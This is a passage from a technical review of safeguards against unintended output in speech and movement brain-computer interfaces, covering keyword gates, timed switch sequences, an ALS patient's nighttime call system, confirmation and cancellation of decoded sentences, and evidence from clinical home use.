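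Some of these cases have fairly simple remedies. A microphone could detect when someone in the room says the phrase, and the software could ignore the neural signal for the next few seconds. Users could also choose their own phrase and keep it off the screen. For accidental thoughts, He and colleagues describe a more general approach, requiring two signs of intention before the system allows output, such as a detected speech attempt and a deliberate muscle signal. This should reduce false unlocks considerably if the two signs rarely occur together by chance, but it requires a muscle the user can still control.

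### Locking it again

Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that a speech BCI needs reliable deactivation as well as reliable activation. Kunz and colleagues used 80 trials to test whether the phrase led to output at the start of a sentence, but they report no trials in which T12 used it to stop the output. Yet when Weiler suggested that the user would repeat the phrase to turn the system off, Kunz agreed and added that accuracy was nearly 99% for detecting the keyword "on and off". The New York Times also described the password as turning decoding on and off.

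Using one phrase for both unlocking and locking would also create a problem, because each detection would open or close the gate depending on its current state. If the system missed the phrase when the user tried to lock it, the user might think it was locked and carry on thinking privately while the words appeared. At a miss rate of 2.5%, this would happen about once every two days to a person who locked the system 20 times a day. With a separate phrase for locking, the user could at least repeat it without opening the gate.

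The system could also lock without a locking phrase, either after each sentence or after a few seconds without speech. Locking after each sentence keeps the decoder unlocked for the least time, but the user has to imagine the keyword before every sentence. For a short sentence such as "I need good music", which has 13 phonemes to the keyword's 14, unlocking would take more effort than the message.

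Imagining a phrase before each sentence would quickly become tiresome in conversation. T15, who uses attempted speech and has no keyword gate, produced about 48 sentences per hour of personal use. At two seconds per phrase, he would have spent about 100 hours imagining them over nearly two years.

A timeout takes less effort, but it works less well for inner speech than for attempted speech. The decoder soon detects silence when a person stops trying to speak, but a person who stops composing a message in inner speech may start thinking about something else in words. The decoder would treat those words as part of the message, and the timer might never run out.

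The same problem occurs in the middle of a message. If a user unlocks the system, imagines "I'd love to come on Sunday" and then thinks "if I can't get out of it", the gate won't block the second part, because it protects private thought only while it is locked.

### Intention without identity

The phrase was meant to separate what T12 wanted to say from what she was only thinking. Kunz, Willett and The New York Times all call it a password, but a password normally shows who someone is, because other people aren't supposed to know it. This system has little need to check who is thinking the phrase, since only the person with the implant can imagine it for the decoder. The gate was just as useful after T12's phrase appeared in a newspaper.

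An imagined keyword is fairly good evidence of intention because people seldom think of it for any other reason. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* treats whether a neural signal is meant to communicate as a key ethical difference between decoding strategies. Inner speech often isn't meant to communicate, and the keyword lets the user add that intent. But the keyword unlocks decoding for a period of time, and doesn't show that the user meant to release every sentence in that period or agreed to let anyone store the recordings.

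The keyword also protects much less against other people than against accidental decoding. Someone might make the user think of the phrase by saying it aloud or asking what it is. Anyone who controls the software can remove the keyword requirement. The bioethicist Cohen Marcus Lionel Brown told The New York Times that such methods would give patients more power over what they share "if implemented faithfully", but the user can't tell from a blank screen whether they have been.

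T12, the only person known to have tested the keyword gate, still had some use of her hands and communicated mainly with a writing board or a tablet, so she could have unlocked a decoder by pressing a button instead. A keyword would be more useful to someone like T17, who can move only his eyes, but his inner speech data consist of single words, and Kunz and colleagues didn't test the gate with him.

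## Switches and timed sequences for clicks, cursors and devices

A click comes from a single attempted movement, such as closing a hand, so it gives the software much less to check than an imagined keyword does. Designers of movement decoders therefore rely mostly on how long a signal lasts and whether several signals arrive at the right intervals.

These rules make false activations rarer but commands slower. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from a woman in the Netherlands with late-stage ALS, who used a click decoder to call for help at night. Each call took her about a minute and a half. The system made a false call on about one night in 12, and roughly one in five of her attempts to call failed.

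### From cued trials to a brain switch

Many early BCIs avoided the problem of unintended commands by accepting commands only at fixed times. During those times, the decoder assumed that a command was coming. *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection* points out that a speller built this way gives random output if the user stops to think.

Around 2000, the engineers Steven Mason and Gary Birch built a switch that users could operate whenever they liked. *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface* calls it the first BCI for self-paced control. The switch searched scalp recordings for the pattern that goes with bending a finger. Such a switch outputs 1 when it detects the movement and 0 otherwise, according to *Performance of a Self-Paced Brain Computer Interface*. It has to output 0 during everything else the user might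 be doing, including "thinking about a problem or lunch".

That 0 is an explicit idle class, an output that means "do nothing". The "rest" label in Candrea and colleagues' click decoder has the same function. A classifier without an idle class must choose one of its commands even when none fits.

A decoder with an idle class can still issue a wrong command when the user does something that is neither rest nor a command. Suppose a decoder is trained to recognize only rest and left-hand and right-hand movements, and the user tries to shift a foot. The decoder would detect that the user was not resting, then label the attempt as left or right. *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) addresses this with one stage that separates rest from activity and another that rejects activity matching none of the trained commands.

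*Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces*, a 2018 review, found that most trials of motor BCIs still decoded the user's intentions only within cued periods, so an operator had to switch the system on and off. Those trials could show how well people controlled a cursor or an arm, but not what the decoder would have done between cues.

### Holding, dwelling and locking out

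The simplest timing rule requires the signal to last for a set time. In their first test, Candrea and colleagues required ten "grasp" votes in a row, or about one second, before the system clicked. The participant used these clicks to choose symbols on a medical communication board. The decoder detected 93% of his attempts and made no false clicks, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, but these results come from one session.

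The best threshold can change when the decoder changes. After a drop in signal strength, Candrea and colleagues trained a new detector and tested every threshold from two votes to seven. Six votes out of seven gave the best balance, although four had worked well with the old detector. The new detector caught 94.8% of attempts and made about 12 false clicks an hour.

Chetty, Kacker and colleagues (2025), in *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, describe a decoder for the Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that doctors place in a vein beside the motor cortex. The software detects bursts of high-frequency activity that stay above a set power for a minimum time, and it clicks when the number of bursts and their rate of change pass a threshold. It blocks the click if the signal is very strong, because such a signal is more likely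 to be electrical interference than an attempted movement.

Chetty and colleagues report consistently high accuracy, but their test was not designed to measure false clicks over a day. Each run included ten attempts and ten rest periods of ten seconds, during which participants looked at a circle on the screen. One false click in those 100 seconds of rest would correspond to 36 an hour but would lower the run's accuracy by only five percentage points. Several false clicks in the same rest period would count as one error.

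Candrea and colleagues cite an earlier trial of the device in which accuracy in choosing one of five targets rose from about 82% with a 0.9-second delay to 97.4% with a 2.5-second delay.

A lock-out period prevents double clicks but not false ones. With a one-second lock-out, a decoder that misread the user's state could still click almost 3,600 times an hour.

Cursor systems often use a dwell rule, which selects a target only after the pointer has stayed on it for a set time. Rubin, Hosman and colleagues (2022), in *Learned Motor Patterns Are Replayed in Human Motor Cortex during Sleep*, used dwell times of one second for calibration and 0.3 seconds for a game. The rule prevents the pointer from selecting everything it crosses, but a pointer left on a "send" button while the user was reading would still press it. A dwell rule therefore works best with a separate way to turn control off,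 such as the gaze-operated button in T15's home system.

### Arms and wheelchairs

Hourly false-activation rates for brain-controlled robotic arms and wheelchairs are hard to find, partly because researchers can't see what the user intended. *Self-Paced (Asynchronous) BCI Control of a Wheelchair in Virtual Environments*, a case study of one man with tetraplegia, describes two ways around this. The system can tell the user when to act, but this removes some of the freedom that researchers want to test. Alternatively, the user can report each error immediately, which is difficult for someone who can barely move or speak.

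*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) groups safety observations into clinical harm, the state of tissue and blood vessels, technical integrity, and the consequences of losing a function the user relies on. A missed activation could come under the last category, but an unwanted arm movement doesn't clearly fit any of them unless it injures someone.

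A decoder that controls a physical device should probably have a switch or timed sequence, because a false command to the device can be impossible to undo. The 2018 review similarly notes that errors matter more with orthoses, powered braces that move the user's own limb, than with a cursor on a screen. The best timing rule also depends on the command. A user might accept a slow, deliberate sequence to unlock a wheelchair, but the same sequence would be dangerous as the only way to stop it.

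### A daytime decoder at night

The Utrecht participant was 58 when she joined the study in 2015. She could not speak, and she breathed with a ventilator. Surgeons placed electrode strips on the surface of her brain, and she made clicks by trying to tap the fingers of her right hand.

Her system got two commands from this one signal. A brief attempt produced a click. An attempt that kept the signal raised for more than 7.6 seconds produced an "escape", which left a menu or opened a window for calling a caregiver. During the day, the longer attempt could also wake the system from standby, so it served as a brain switch.

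Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024) report in *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* that for more than three years, a woman with ALS could get a caregiver's attention only through her BCI. Turning it off at night would have left her unable to call anyone.

Leaving the daytime decoders on would have been no better, because they produced 245 unintended clicks and 13 unintended escapes an hour on her night recordings. The longer hold time made escapes about 19 times rarer than clicks, but there was still one every four or five minutes, and each would have opened the window for calling a caregiver.

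The decoders were highly accurate by day during the same period, so poor daytime tuning doesn't explain the errors. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports that her signals were stronger and more variable at night in both frequency bands the decoders used.

The sleeping motor cortex may also repeat what a person practised during the day. In Rubin and colleagues' study, a man with a spinal cord injury spent a day moving a cursor to four targets, mostly in the same order. The researchers then ran his cursor decoder on recordings of his sleep. The decoded path matched the practised sequence 85 times in ten hours, compared with 4 times in nine hours the night before. These counts depend on how close a match the researchers required, and no cursor was running, so they do not measure false selections.

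*Reactivation of Motor-Related Gamma Activity in Human NREM Sleep* supports the same conclusion. In nine epilepsy patients, a classifier trained to tell finger movements from rest detected more movement patterns in sleep after a tapping task than in sleep before it. A command that the user has practised until it is reliable may therefore also be detected during sleep. The data from the Utrecht participant can't show whether this happened to her.

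### Calling in time with the ventilator

The night mode required a pattern that her brain was unlikely to produce by chance. It also had to work without a screen, because caregivers taped her eyes shut at night to protect her corneas. The researchers used the rhythm of her ventilator as the cue, since it was already there and didn't disturb her sleep.

1. She turned the night mode on with ordinary clicks, or a caregiver did so on a touch screen. It needed a 30-second calibration, in which she attempted three hand movements. She often made a test call afterwards and repeated the calibration if the call failed.
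2. To call someone, she attempted to move her hand during one ventilator cycle, about four seconds, and rested during the next. She then repeated the pattern.
3. Each time she stopped attempting to move, the low-frequency power in her motor cortex rebounded. The software recorded an event if the power, scaled to the calibration, stayed above a threshold for two seconds.
4. Events had to be 6 to 10 seconds apart. Two ventilator cycles usually took eight seconds, and the margin allowed for imperfect timing and small changes in the ventilator's speed.
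5. The software counted correctly timed events over a sliding window. With the count set to 12, the window was 96 seconds long. It tolerated one missing event. Once there were enough, the system activated and she could call a caregiver.

A simple calculation shows why repetition helps. If each eight-second cycle has the same independent chance p of containing a well-timed event, the chance of activation in a window of n cycles, with one miss allowed, is

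P = pⁿ + n pⁿ⁻¹ (1 − p)

Suppose stray brain activity produces a well-timed event in half of all cycles, and the user produces one in 97% of cycles when she tries.

| Cycles required | Chance of a false call in one window | Chance that a real call succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 93 | 96.5% |
| 11 | 1 in 171 | 95.9% |
| 12 | 1 in 315 | 95.1% |

Each added cycle nearly halves the false calls and barely affects the real ones. The tolerance for one miss matters more to the user. Without it, only 69% of real calls would succeed at 12 cycles, although false calls would be 13 times rarer. (The probabilities are invented, and real events are not independent. A restless hour could produce many stray events, and a tired user could miss several in a row.)

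### Zero false calls in the data used for tuning

Before she used the night mode at home, the researchers tested the chosen settings on recordings. The system activated in 13 of 14 attempts in the daytime sessions and never activated in the 86.2 hours of night recordings.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers developed the method on the same 17 nights and chose settings that would produce very few false activations on them. The count of zero partly reflects this tuning.

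Seventeen nights would be a small test even with new data, because a system that makes a false call on 8% of nights, as this one later did, would make none in 17 nights about a quarter of the time. The recordings also came from her first implanted transmitter, which surgeons replaced in September 2020, just as she began to use the night mode. The home records are therefore much better evidence.

### What happened at home

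She used the BCI on 494 nights between September 2020 and October 2022, and caregivers logged how the night mode performed on 337 of them.

| What happened | Share of logged nights |
|---|---|
| No errors of either kind | 79% |
| No call attempted and no false call | 33% |
| At least one successful call | 58%, with an average of 2.3 calls |
| At least one missed call | 15%, with an average of 2.4 misses |
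| At least one false call | 8% |

The categories overlap, since one night could include a successful call, a missed one and a false one.

The 79% includes the third of nights when she didn't try to call anyone. For someone who needs help, the success rate per attempt is more useful. The averages in the table imply about 450 successful calls and 120 missed ones, so about 21% of her attempts failed. She mostly called for care such as medication or suctioning of her lungs. Each attempt took about a minute and a half, so two failures followed by a success would have meant more than four minutes of concentrated effort before anyone came.

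Assuming eight-hour nights and one false call per affected night, the rate was about one false call per 100 hours, compared with 13 false activations an hour from the daytime decoder. The required signal was about 12 times longer, and false activations were more than a thousand times rarer. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and transmitters, but it suggests that the repeated, timed pattern helped much more than a longer hold would have.

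Caregivers asked her whether each call was real, and in the morning they asked whether any attempts had failed. The count of missed calls therefore depended on her memory of the night and on their reading of her answers. The 157 unlogged nights are a bigger concern because logging became less frequent in the final months, when she used the system more erratically. The table therefore probably overstates performance over the full two years.

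### Which error she preferred

During home use, the researchers changed only the required count. In April 2021 they lowered it from 12 to 11 to reduce missed calls, and about two weeks later they lowered it to 10. There were two false calls the next night. The researchers went back to 11 because she preferred fewer false calls, even if that meant more missed ones.

One bad night is weak evidence that 10 was the wrong setting, since about 8% of nights had a false call anyway. The change from 12 to 11 is also hard to evaluate. From April 2021 to March 2022, 9% of nights had a false call and 14% had a missed call, almost the same rates as over the whole log.

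The participant in Candrea and colleagues' study had made the opposite choice, but he could delete a wrong letter, whereas each of her false calls woke two people. She and her caregivers found one false call every 12 nights acceptable, but the caregivers became reluctant to rely on the system when false calls increased. Avoiding false calls may therefore have made the caregivers more likely to come when she did call.

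She considered the long sequence usable, particularly because she had no alternative. A better design might detect when she was asleep and require the full sequence only then. The researchers couldn't build such a detector because their recordings weren't good enough, and they suggest that it may need signals from other parts of the brain.

### When nobody could check

The user could signal to caregivers through the BCI only that she wanted someone. They found out why by asking yes-or-no questions, which she answered by moving the corner of her mouth. She used the same movement to confirm that she had meant to call.

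As her disease progressed, the movement became inconsistent and hard to interpret. Vansteensel and colleagues report that caregivers grew unsure whether calls were intentional, first at night and later during the day. The caregivers stopped filling in the logs in April 2022 because they could no longer tell real calls from false ones. The night mode stayed on at her request until early October, when she, her caregivers and the researchers agreed to stop using it because both the system and her other communication had become unreliable. By March 2023 she had stopped using the BCI altogether.

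The researchers found no technical malfunction. Her motor cortex still responded strongly when someone brushed her hand, but its response to attempted movement had faded, and scans showed that her brain had shrunk considerably. They think ALS progression is the most likely cause. Lowering the required count might have made calls easier for a while, but it would have produced more false calls at a time when caregivers had no way to recognise them.

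## Checking, correcting and cancelling output after decoding

The caregivers in Utrecht had to ask the woman whether she had meant to make each call, because a click contains no message she could have checked first. A speech BCI can show users the decoded sentence and wait for them to accept or reject it before it speaks or sends anything.

This wait is the most dependable safeguard after decoding, but it adds seconds to every sentence and requires a second way to give commands, usually eye gaze. Systems that speak while they decode avoid the wait but give the user little chance to stop a mistake before someone hears it.

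### Reviewing a sentence first

Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe "first-read" and "first-listen" designs, where the user reads or hears a draft and then decides whether to release it. T15's home system is first-read. If a word is wrong, he can edit the text by gaze or with the neural cursor, type on an on-screen keyboard, or switch to a mode in which he attempts to say the letters one by one. Card and colleagues also gave him a list of recent sentences, so he can hold one back and play it later.

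Sankaran and colleagues suggest two other ways to correct errors. The system could offer the next most likely words as alternatives, or the user could repeat a phrase so that the decoder can combine evidence from both attempts.

Designers face an important choice about what the system does when the user doesn't respond to a decoded sentence. If the system requires confirmation, it doesn't speak the sentence, so a user who falls asleep or can't reach the button has a missed activation. If it speaks unless the user cancels, it says the sentence aloud in the same situation. Cancelling takes less effort than confirming when most sentences are right, but it fails when the user is inattentive, which is also when unintended output is most likely.

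### Speech that comes out during decoding

Streaming systems produce sound in short steps while the user is still attempting the sentence. According to Yang and colleagues, Littlejohn's system advances in steps of 80 milliseconds and the instantaneous voice system in steps of 10. Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again* reports that Ann, who uses the 80-millisecond system, hears her sentence within a second, whereas earlier systems waited for her to finish.

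| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| T15's system: a word appears on the screen | 0.16–0.24 s (estimated) |
| T15's system: final text, under 20 words | 1.2 s after he stops (median) |
| T15's system: final text, 20 words or more | 5.2 s after he stops (median) |
| T15's system: selecting a button by gaze | 0.5–1.0 s |
| Ann's system: speech becomes audible | Within about 1 s |
| Instantaneous voice system: computing each sound | Under 0.01 s, plus audio playback |

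At his average speed, T15 takes about 11 seconds to attempt a ten-word sentence. If listeners hear only the version he has reviewed, they wait at least 12 seconds, and longer if T15 reads it carefully or changes a word. With a streaming system, they hear the first word almost at once.

A stop command can cut a streamed sentence short but can't take back what people have already heard. If the user needs half a second to notice a wrong word and then selects a stop button by gaze, the voice continues for 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. That is about one more word at 50 words a minute, or three at a normal speaking rate of 150. A one-word answer such as "yes" is over before the user can stop it. Sankaran and colleagues point out that the user then has to say something else to correct it.

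Streaming can also reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison of three speech synthesis methods on the same recordings of attempted speech, scored by how well a speech recogniser could transcribe the output. The slowest method, which decoded text first and rescored it with a language model, had a word error rate of 20.6% but took almost twice the audio's length to produce it. The fastest, which went directly from brain activity to units of sound, took 6% of the audio's length and had a word error rate of 105.4%. The third was in between on both measures. These were laboratory versions, so the figures don't apply to either clinical streaming system.

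Errors may be easier to notice when a decoder synthesizes sound directly than when it produces text, because garbled noise does not sound like something the user meant to say.

### How a weak signal becomes a fluent sentence

A text decoder weighs evidence from the brain against how common each sentence is in ordinary text. Bayes' rule, applied earlier to the keyword gate, gives a simplified picture of the result. Suppose a user attempts to say "call Nat", and the language model considers "call now" 50 times as likely. If these are the only two candidates, the result depends on the strength of the signal:

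| Neural evidence for "call Nat" over "call now" | Decoded text | Probability given to that text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | call Nat | 95% |
| 10 to 1 | call now | 83% |
| 1 to 1 (pure noise) | call now | 98% |

In the second row, the brain signal favours the right name, but the language model outweighs it. Repeating the phrase would help if the second attempt gave independent evidence of the same strength, because the combined ratio of 100 to 1 would outweigh the language model. In the last row, the signal contains no information, so the decoder outputs the more common phrase. Yang and colleagues warn that names, negations and unusual expressions are particularly at risk, and these are often the words that matter most in a message.

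The clearest evidence that text decoders can produce sentences from noise comes from scalp recordings of people reading. Yang and colleagues describe an audit in which several such decoders scored about as well on noise as on real recordings. Some earlier evaluations had also given decoders the correct preceding words during the test, which makes the next word much easier to guess.

Sharing words with the correct sentence isn't good evidence that a decoder's output captures the meaning either. In another comparison of decoders for scalp recordings, the model whose output shared the most words with the original sentences did no better than chance when its text was used to pick the correct sentence out of 24.

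These results don't apply directly to implants, whose signals are much stronger. When other researchers replaced the brain evidence in a brain-scan decoder with random scores, its performance fell to chance, so it depended on the brain despite its strong language model. T15's accuracy on test sentences would be impossible without good neural evidence. The risk is greatest when the signal is weak, for instance because the user is tired or isn't trying to speak.

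T15 marked several fluent outputs as incorrect, including "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" and a longer one containing "i want to get access to the premium waters for the anna doll". A listener would probably question the second, but might take the first for a clumsy remark. The synthetic voice makes errors harder to notice, because it sounds like T15 and reads correct and incorrect decodings in the same way.

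For the first 31 sessions of the 2024 study, Card and colleagues tried to establish what the participant had meant to say in 1,189 conversational sentences. They asked him, considered the context and examined the phoneme probabilities, and could establish the intended wording of 77.8% of the sentences. A listener in everyday conversation can also ask him, but does not have the phoneme probabilities.

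### Showing doubt or withholding words

One remedy is to mark uncertain words on the screen or leave them out. Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that evaluations of speech BCIs should include uncertainty, and Sankaran and colleagues propose listing likely alternatives, which would show uncertainty indirectly. Neither paper measures whether such displays help users catch errors.

In the "call Nat" example, the decoder's final probability is highest, at 98%, when the signal is pure noise, so a display based on it would show the highest confidence when the brain had contributed nothing. A better display would also show how well each word fits the neural signal alone. It could highlight "now" because the signal fit another word better, or warn that the signal didn't fit any word better than the others.

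Withholding uncertain output reduces unintended words but also drops some intended ones. Silva and colleagues' system applies its 65% threshold only to whether the user was trying to speak. A similar threshold for individual words would tend to remove rare names and unusual phrases. Asking the user about a doubtful word would avoid losing it but would interrupt them again.

### Using the brain's response to a mistake

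People produce a recognisable brain response when they notice an error. Researchers call it an error-related potential. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* explains that it occurs when people make mistakes themselves and also when they watch or use a machine that makes one. A BCI could therefore use it to cancel output without a deliberate command:

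1. The system shows or plays a decoded item.
2. It records the user's brain activity for a short time afterwards.
3. A second decoder, trained on responses to right and wrong outputs, scores that activity.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the system deletes the item or holds it back.

In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), participants pressed a button on error trials but not on correct trials. Scalp recordings showed a dip about 200 milliseconds after the press and a peak at about 300 milliseconds. Movement may account for some of the difference between error and correct trials, so a person with paralysis might produce a weaker response than these recordings suggest.

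Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, reviewed more than a decade of work and found consistent evidence that a computer can detect the brain's response to a single error, without averaging over many. They describe using this response to correct the machine's action and to retrain the decoder so that it makes fewer errors.

*Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) reports an early live test of automatic cancelling in a speller that eleven people operated through scalp recordings. The second decoder, which detected error-related potentials, classified 89.1% of the brain responses correctly, and spelling speed rose by 49% on average. People whose spelling was least accurate gained the most.

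The 89.1% accuracy figure does not separate missed errors from false cancellations, in which the system deletes something the user wanted. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the speller was right. If 90% of the letters were correct, a canceller that never cancelled anything would be 90% accurate. The increase in speed is better evidence that the method helped.

This method is harder to apply to speech. In *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán (2020) note that few studies had looked for these responses while people were busy with another BCI task, especially one with continuous feedback. Someone using a streaming voice is in that position because they are already attempting the next word when they hear the last one.

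The response also comes after the user has perceived the error. In a first-read system, that is early enough to keep the sentence from being spoken. In a streaming system, other people have already heard the wrong word, so the canceller can stop only what follows. It can't help if the user is asleep or doesn't notice the mistake.

Recording the response may require extra hardware. Schmidt and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp, whereas speech implants record from a small area of motor cortex. Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues studied error detection with electrodes inside the cortex (*Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, 2023). But their interface controlled finger movements, and a finger moving the wrong way is a simpler error than one wrong word in a sentence.

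### What an imperfect canceller does

Schmidt and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.90, which means the decoder would score a random response to an error higher than a random response to a correct letter 90% of the time. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, this figure would also determine how many errors the canceller catches at each rate of false cancellation.

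Suppose a speech BCI with such a canceller produces 100 sentences, of which the user intended 90:

| False cancellation rate | Intended sentences cancelled (of 90) | Unintended sentences cancelled (of 10) | Unintended sentences released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 18.0 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

At a 10% rate, the canceller cuts false activations from ten to three, but it also deletes nine sentences the user wanted to say. If the speech detector had already missed 2% of attempts, only 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% would get through both steps, so missed activations would rise from 2% to 11.8%.

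Each stricter setting loses more intended sentences for every unintended one it stops. Moving from 5% to 10% loses 4.5 more intended sentences and stops about 1.4 more unintended ones. That is worthwhile only if an unintended sentence is more than three times as bad as having to repeat an intended one, which seems likely for a private thought but less so for a stray "hello".

The canceller is least useful when the decoder is already accurate. If only two of the 100 sentences were unintended, the 10% setting would delete about ten intended sentences to stop 1.4 unintended ones. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that the least accurate spellers benefited most.

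A speech BCI could use the same signal more gently by holding a suspicious sentence and asking the user to confirm it. After a false alarm, the user would have to make one more selection but would not lose any words. This works only when output is reviewed before release, because a streaming system releases words as it decodes them.

### The cost of checking, with and without gaze

Confirming sentences takes little time in total. Confirming each of T15's 183,060 sentences with one gaze selection would have added 25 to 51 hours overall, around 1% of the time he spent on personal use. But each delay comes when another person is waiting for an answer, and *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* notes that both "go" and "veto" commands add such delays.

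It is not known how much checking and correcting output tires users. Card and colleagues did not assess fatigue systematically, but they observed that it affected decoding accuracy. A tired user may therefore have more errors to correct and less energy to correct them.

The best control for these commands depends on the size of the target. In T15's tests with targets about 2 centimetres wide, the neural cursor transmitted 2.90 bits per second and gaze 0.80. With targets of about 4.5 centimetres, gaze transmitted 2.59 bits per second and the neural cursor 1.67. These results suggest using a large gaze-operated button to stop speech and the neural cursor to select a single word, although T15 usually used gaze for the whole BCI interface.

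Many people with late-stage ALS can't use an eye tracker. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues list reasons including difficulty keeping the head still, weakening eye muscles, tired eyes, and pupils widened by the muscle relaxant baclofen. *Visual ERP-based brain–computer interface use*, a set of case studies of people with impaired eye movement, adds that some may be unable to complete the tracker's calibration.

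These users need another reliable signal. Sankaran and colleagues suggest attempted hand movements, which a speech implant can distinguish well from attempted speech, or any remaining foot movement or vocal sound. Attempted speech commands are another possibility. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* describes a person with ALS who used six of them to control computer applications, without timing cues. Median accuracy was 90.59% over three months with no recalibration. At that rate, nearly one command in ten goes wrong, so an important message should probably require more than a single "send" command.

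Losing control of gaze also makes it harder to read a draft. The system could instead play the sentence through an earphone, which would take about four seconds for ten words at a normal speaking rate. The user could then attempt to squeeze a hand to release it. Hearing the draft might trigger the speech decoder, so the system would have to ignore speech activity during playback.

### Who is responsible for the words

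Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues report a common view that users are responsible for output to the extent that they controlled it and could foresee it. A user may meet only one of these conditions. For example, if a streaming system speaks an insult to a relative before its user can stop it, the user has no control over the insult but may have known that the device sometimes speaks by mistake.

In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, the philosophers Hannah Maslen and Stephen Rainey separate the act of producing an utterance from its content. They argue that a user who knew the risk might be to blame for letting the device speak but not for what it said. In their account, users own the content if they would endorse it on reflection, knowing that the device helped shape it.

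Maslen and Rainey discuss a stricter condition for responsibility, set by the legal scholar Nita Farahany. She holds that the person must identify with the action as their own and that informed observers must be able to attribute it to them. Maslen and Rainey reply that someone can knowingly control a device and still feel estranged from what it does, so a failure to identify with the action shouldn't settle whether the person is responsible.

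Being able to foresee a speech BCI's errors seems a weak reason to blame a user who has no other way to speak. A driver with faulty brakes can leave the car at home, but a person who turns off an unreliable speech BCI may be unable to talk to anyone. Knowing the risk should count for more when the user could easily have switched to a slower mode that requires confirmation. The device can't take the blame, as van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out, but designers who left out a workable stop command might deserve some.

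A user who reviews a sentence and confirms it before release has accepted its content, even if the language model supplied part of it. Maslen and Rainey contrast speech BCIs with text messaging, where the writer sees the words and then makes a second decision by pressing "send". They think continuous speech can't include this step, and recommend a veto command instead.

But a confirmation can be careless or accidental. T15 estimated that he pressed the wrong accuracy button on less than 1% of sentences, which could still mean up to 1,800 mistakes over the study. Those buttons rated sentences rather than releasing them, but he selected the release buttons in the same way. Mistakenly rating a sentence "correct" also has a lasting effect, because the system trains later decoders on sentences marked as correct.

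One selection is therefore weak evidence of what a user means in matters such as medical consent or legal testimony. Sankaran and colleagues suggest that users confirm such messages with their most reliable signal. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that conversation partners ask further questions, but say they should not keep refusing to believe a user who has repeatedly confirmed an answer.

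If a word is later disputed, stored phoneme probabilities could help show whether it came mainly from the brain signal or the language model. However, storing them would create a detailed record of the user's speech, and T15's privacy mode would leave no such evidence.

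## Clinical trials and long-term home use

Participant T15's speech decoder produced 3,714 "sentences" at home while he was apparently tired or asleep. The number appears in a figure caption in the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with Card and colleagues' article. The caption doesn't give the number of hours he spent in that state, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

Most evidence on unintended output outside the laboratory has a similar gap, because researchers designed the trials to answer other questions.

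### What the trials test

BrainGate2, which T15 joined in 2023, tests whether people with paralysis can safely live with Utah arrays (small grids of silicon electrodes) in their brains. It is open-label, so participants and researchers all know who has the implant. It runs under an investigational device exemption, permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test an unapproved device on people. Card and colleagues note that their article reports findings from data they collected during the trial, not the trial's primary outcomes.

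Researchers running a safety study have to record harms such as infections, but they have no particular reason to count unintended sentences that appear on a monitor. Evidence about those sentences therefore depends on what the software happened to log.

The exemption also determined who was present to notice unintended output. For the first 281 days after surgery, T15 could use the system only with a member of the research team present. He had two to four sessions a week and averaged 3.7 hours on the days he used it. After the FDA permission changed, his care partners could start the system whenever he wanted. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours, usually with no researcher in the room.

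Two company trials of speech implants are at an earlier stage. Basenor's *Neuralink VOICE Trial* describes Neuralink's VOICE trial as an early feasibility study of safety and initial efficacy. The neurotechnology company Paradromics describes its Connect-One trial as an early feasibility study too. Such studies usually involve a few people and let the developer keep changing the device.

### A day with the system

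T15 has publicly identified himself as Casey Harrell. *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, which Harrell wrote with the study's lead author, Card, describes his daily routine. His wife starts the computers, cleans the skin around the connectors on his skull and plugs in the cables. After about five minutes of calibration, he can talk. The whole setup takes about 20 minutes, and the system has run for up to 19 hours without further help. He can't unplug the cables himself, so he needs a care partner to disconnect the implant completely.

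The speech decoder runs in the background all day. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes the software as a set of states, such as idle, speaking and sentence rating. T15 usually moves between them by looking at a button, though he can also use the neural cursor or an attempted gesture. Only the switch from idle to speaking is automatic. It happens when the software detects attempted speech, so a false detection can start a sentence without T15 selecting anything.

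The participant must turn on the cursor decoder with a gaze-controlled button before it can move the cursor. He used the neural cursor for 11.5% of the more than 4,000 hours he spent using the system. By default, the software registers a click when 80% of the decoder's decisions in a 70-millisecond window are "click", but he often lowered this threshold to 60% when he started using the cursor. Like the man with the click-operated speller, he apparently preferred a responsive system to a cautious one. Card and colleagues report the settings he chose but not the rate of false clicks.

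### Sentences at home and in tests

The decoder got 53.3% of the sentences T15 produced at home fully right before any editing, although it got more than 99% of the words right when he repeated sentences from a screen.

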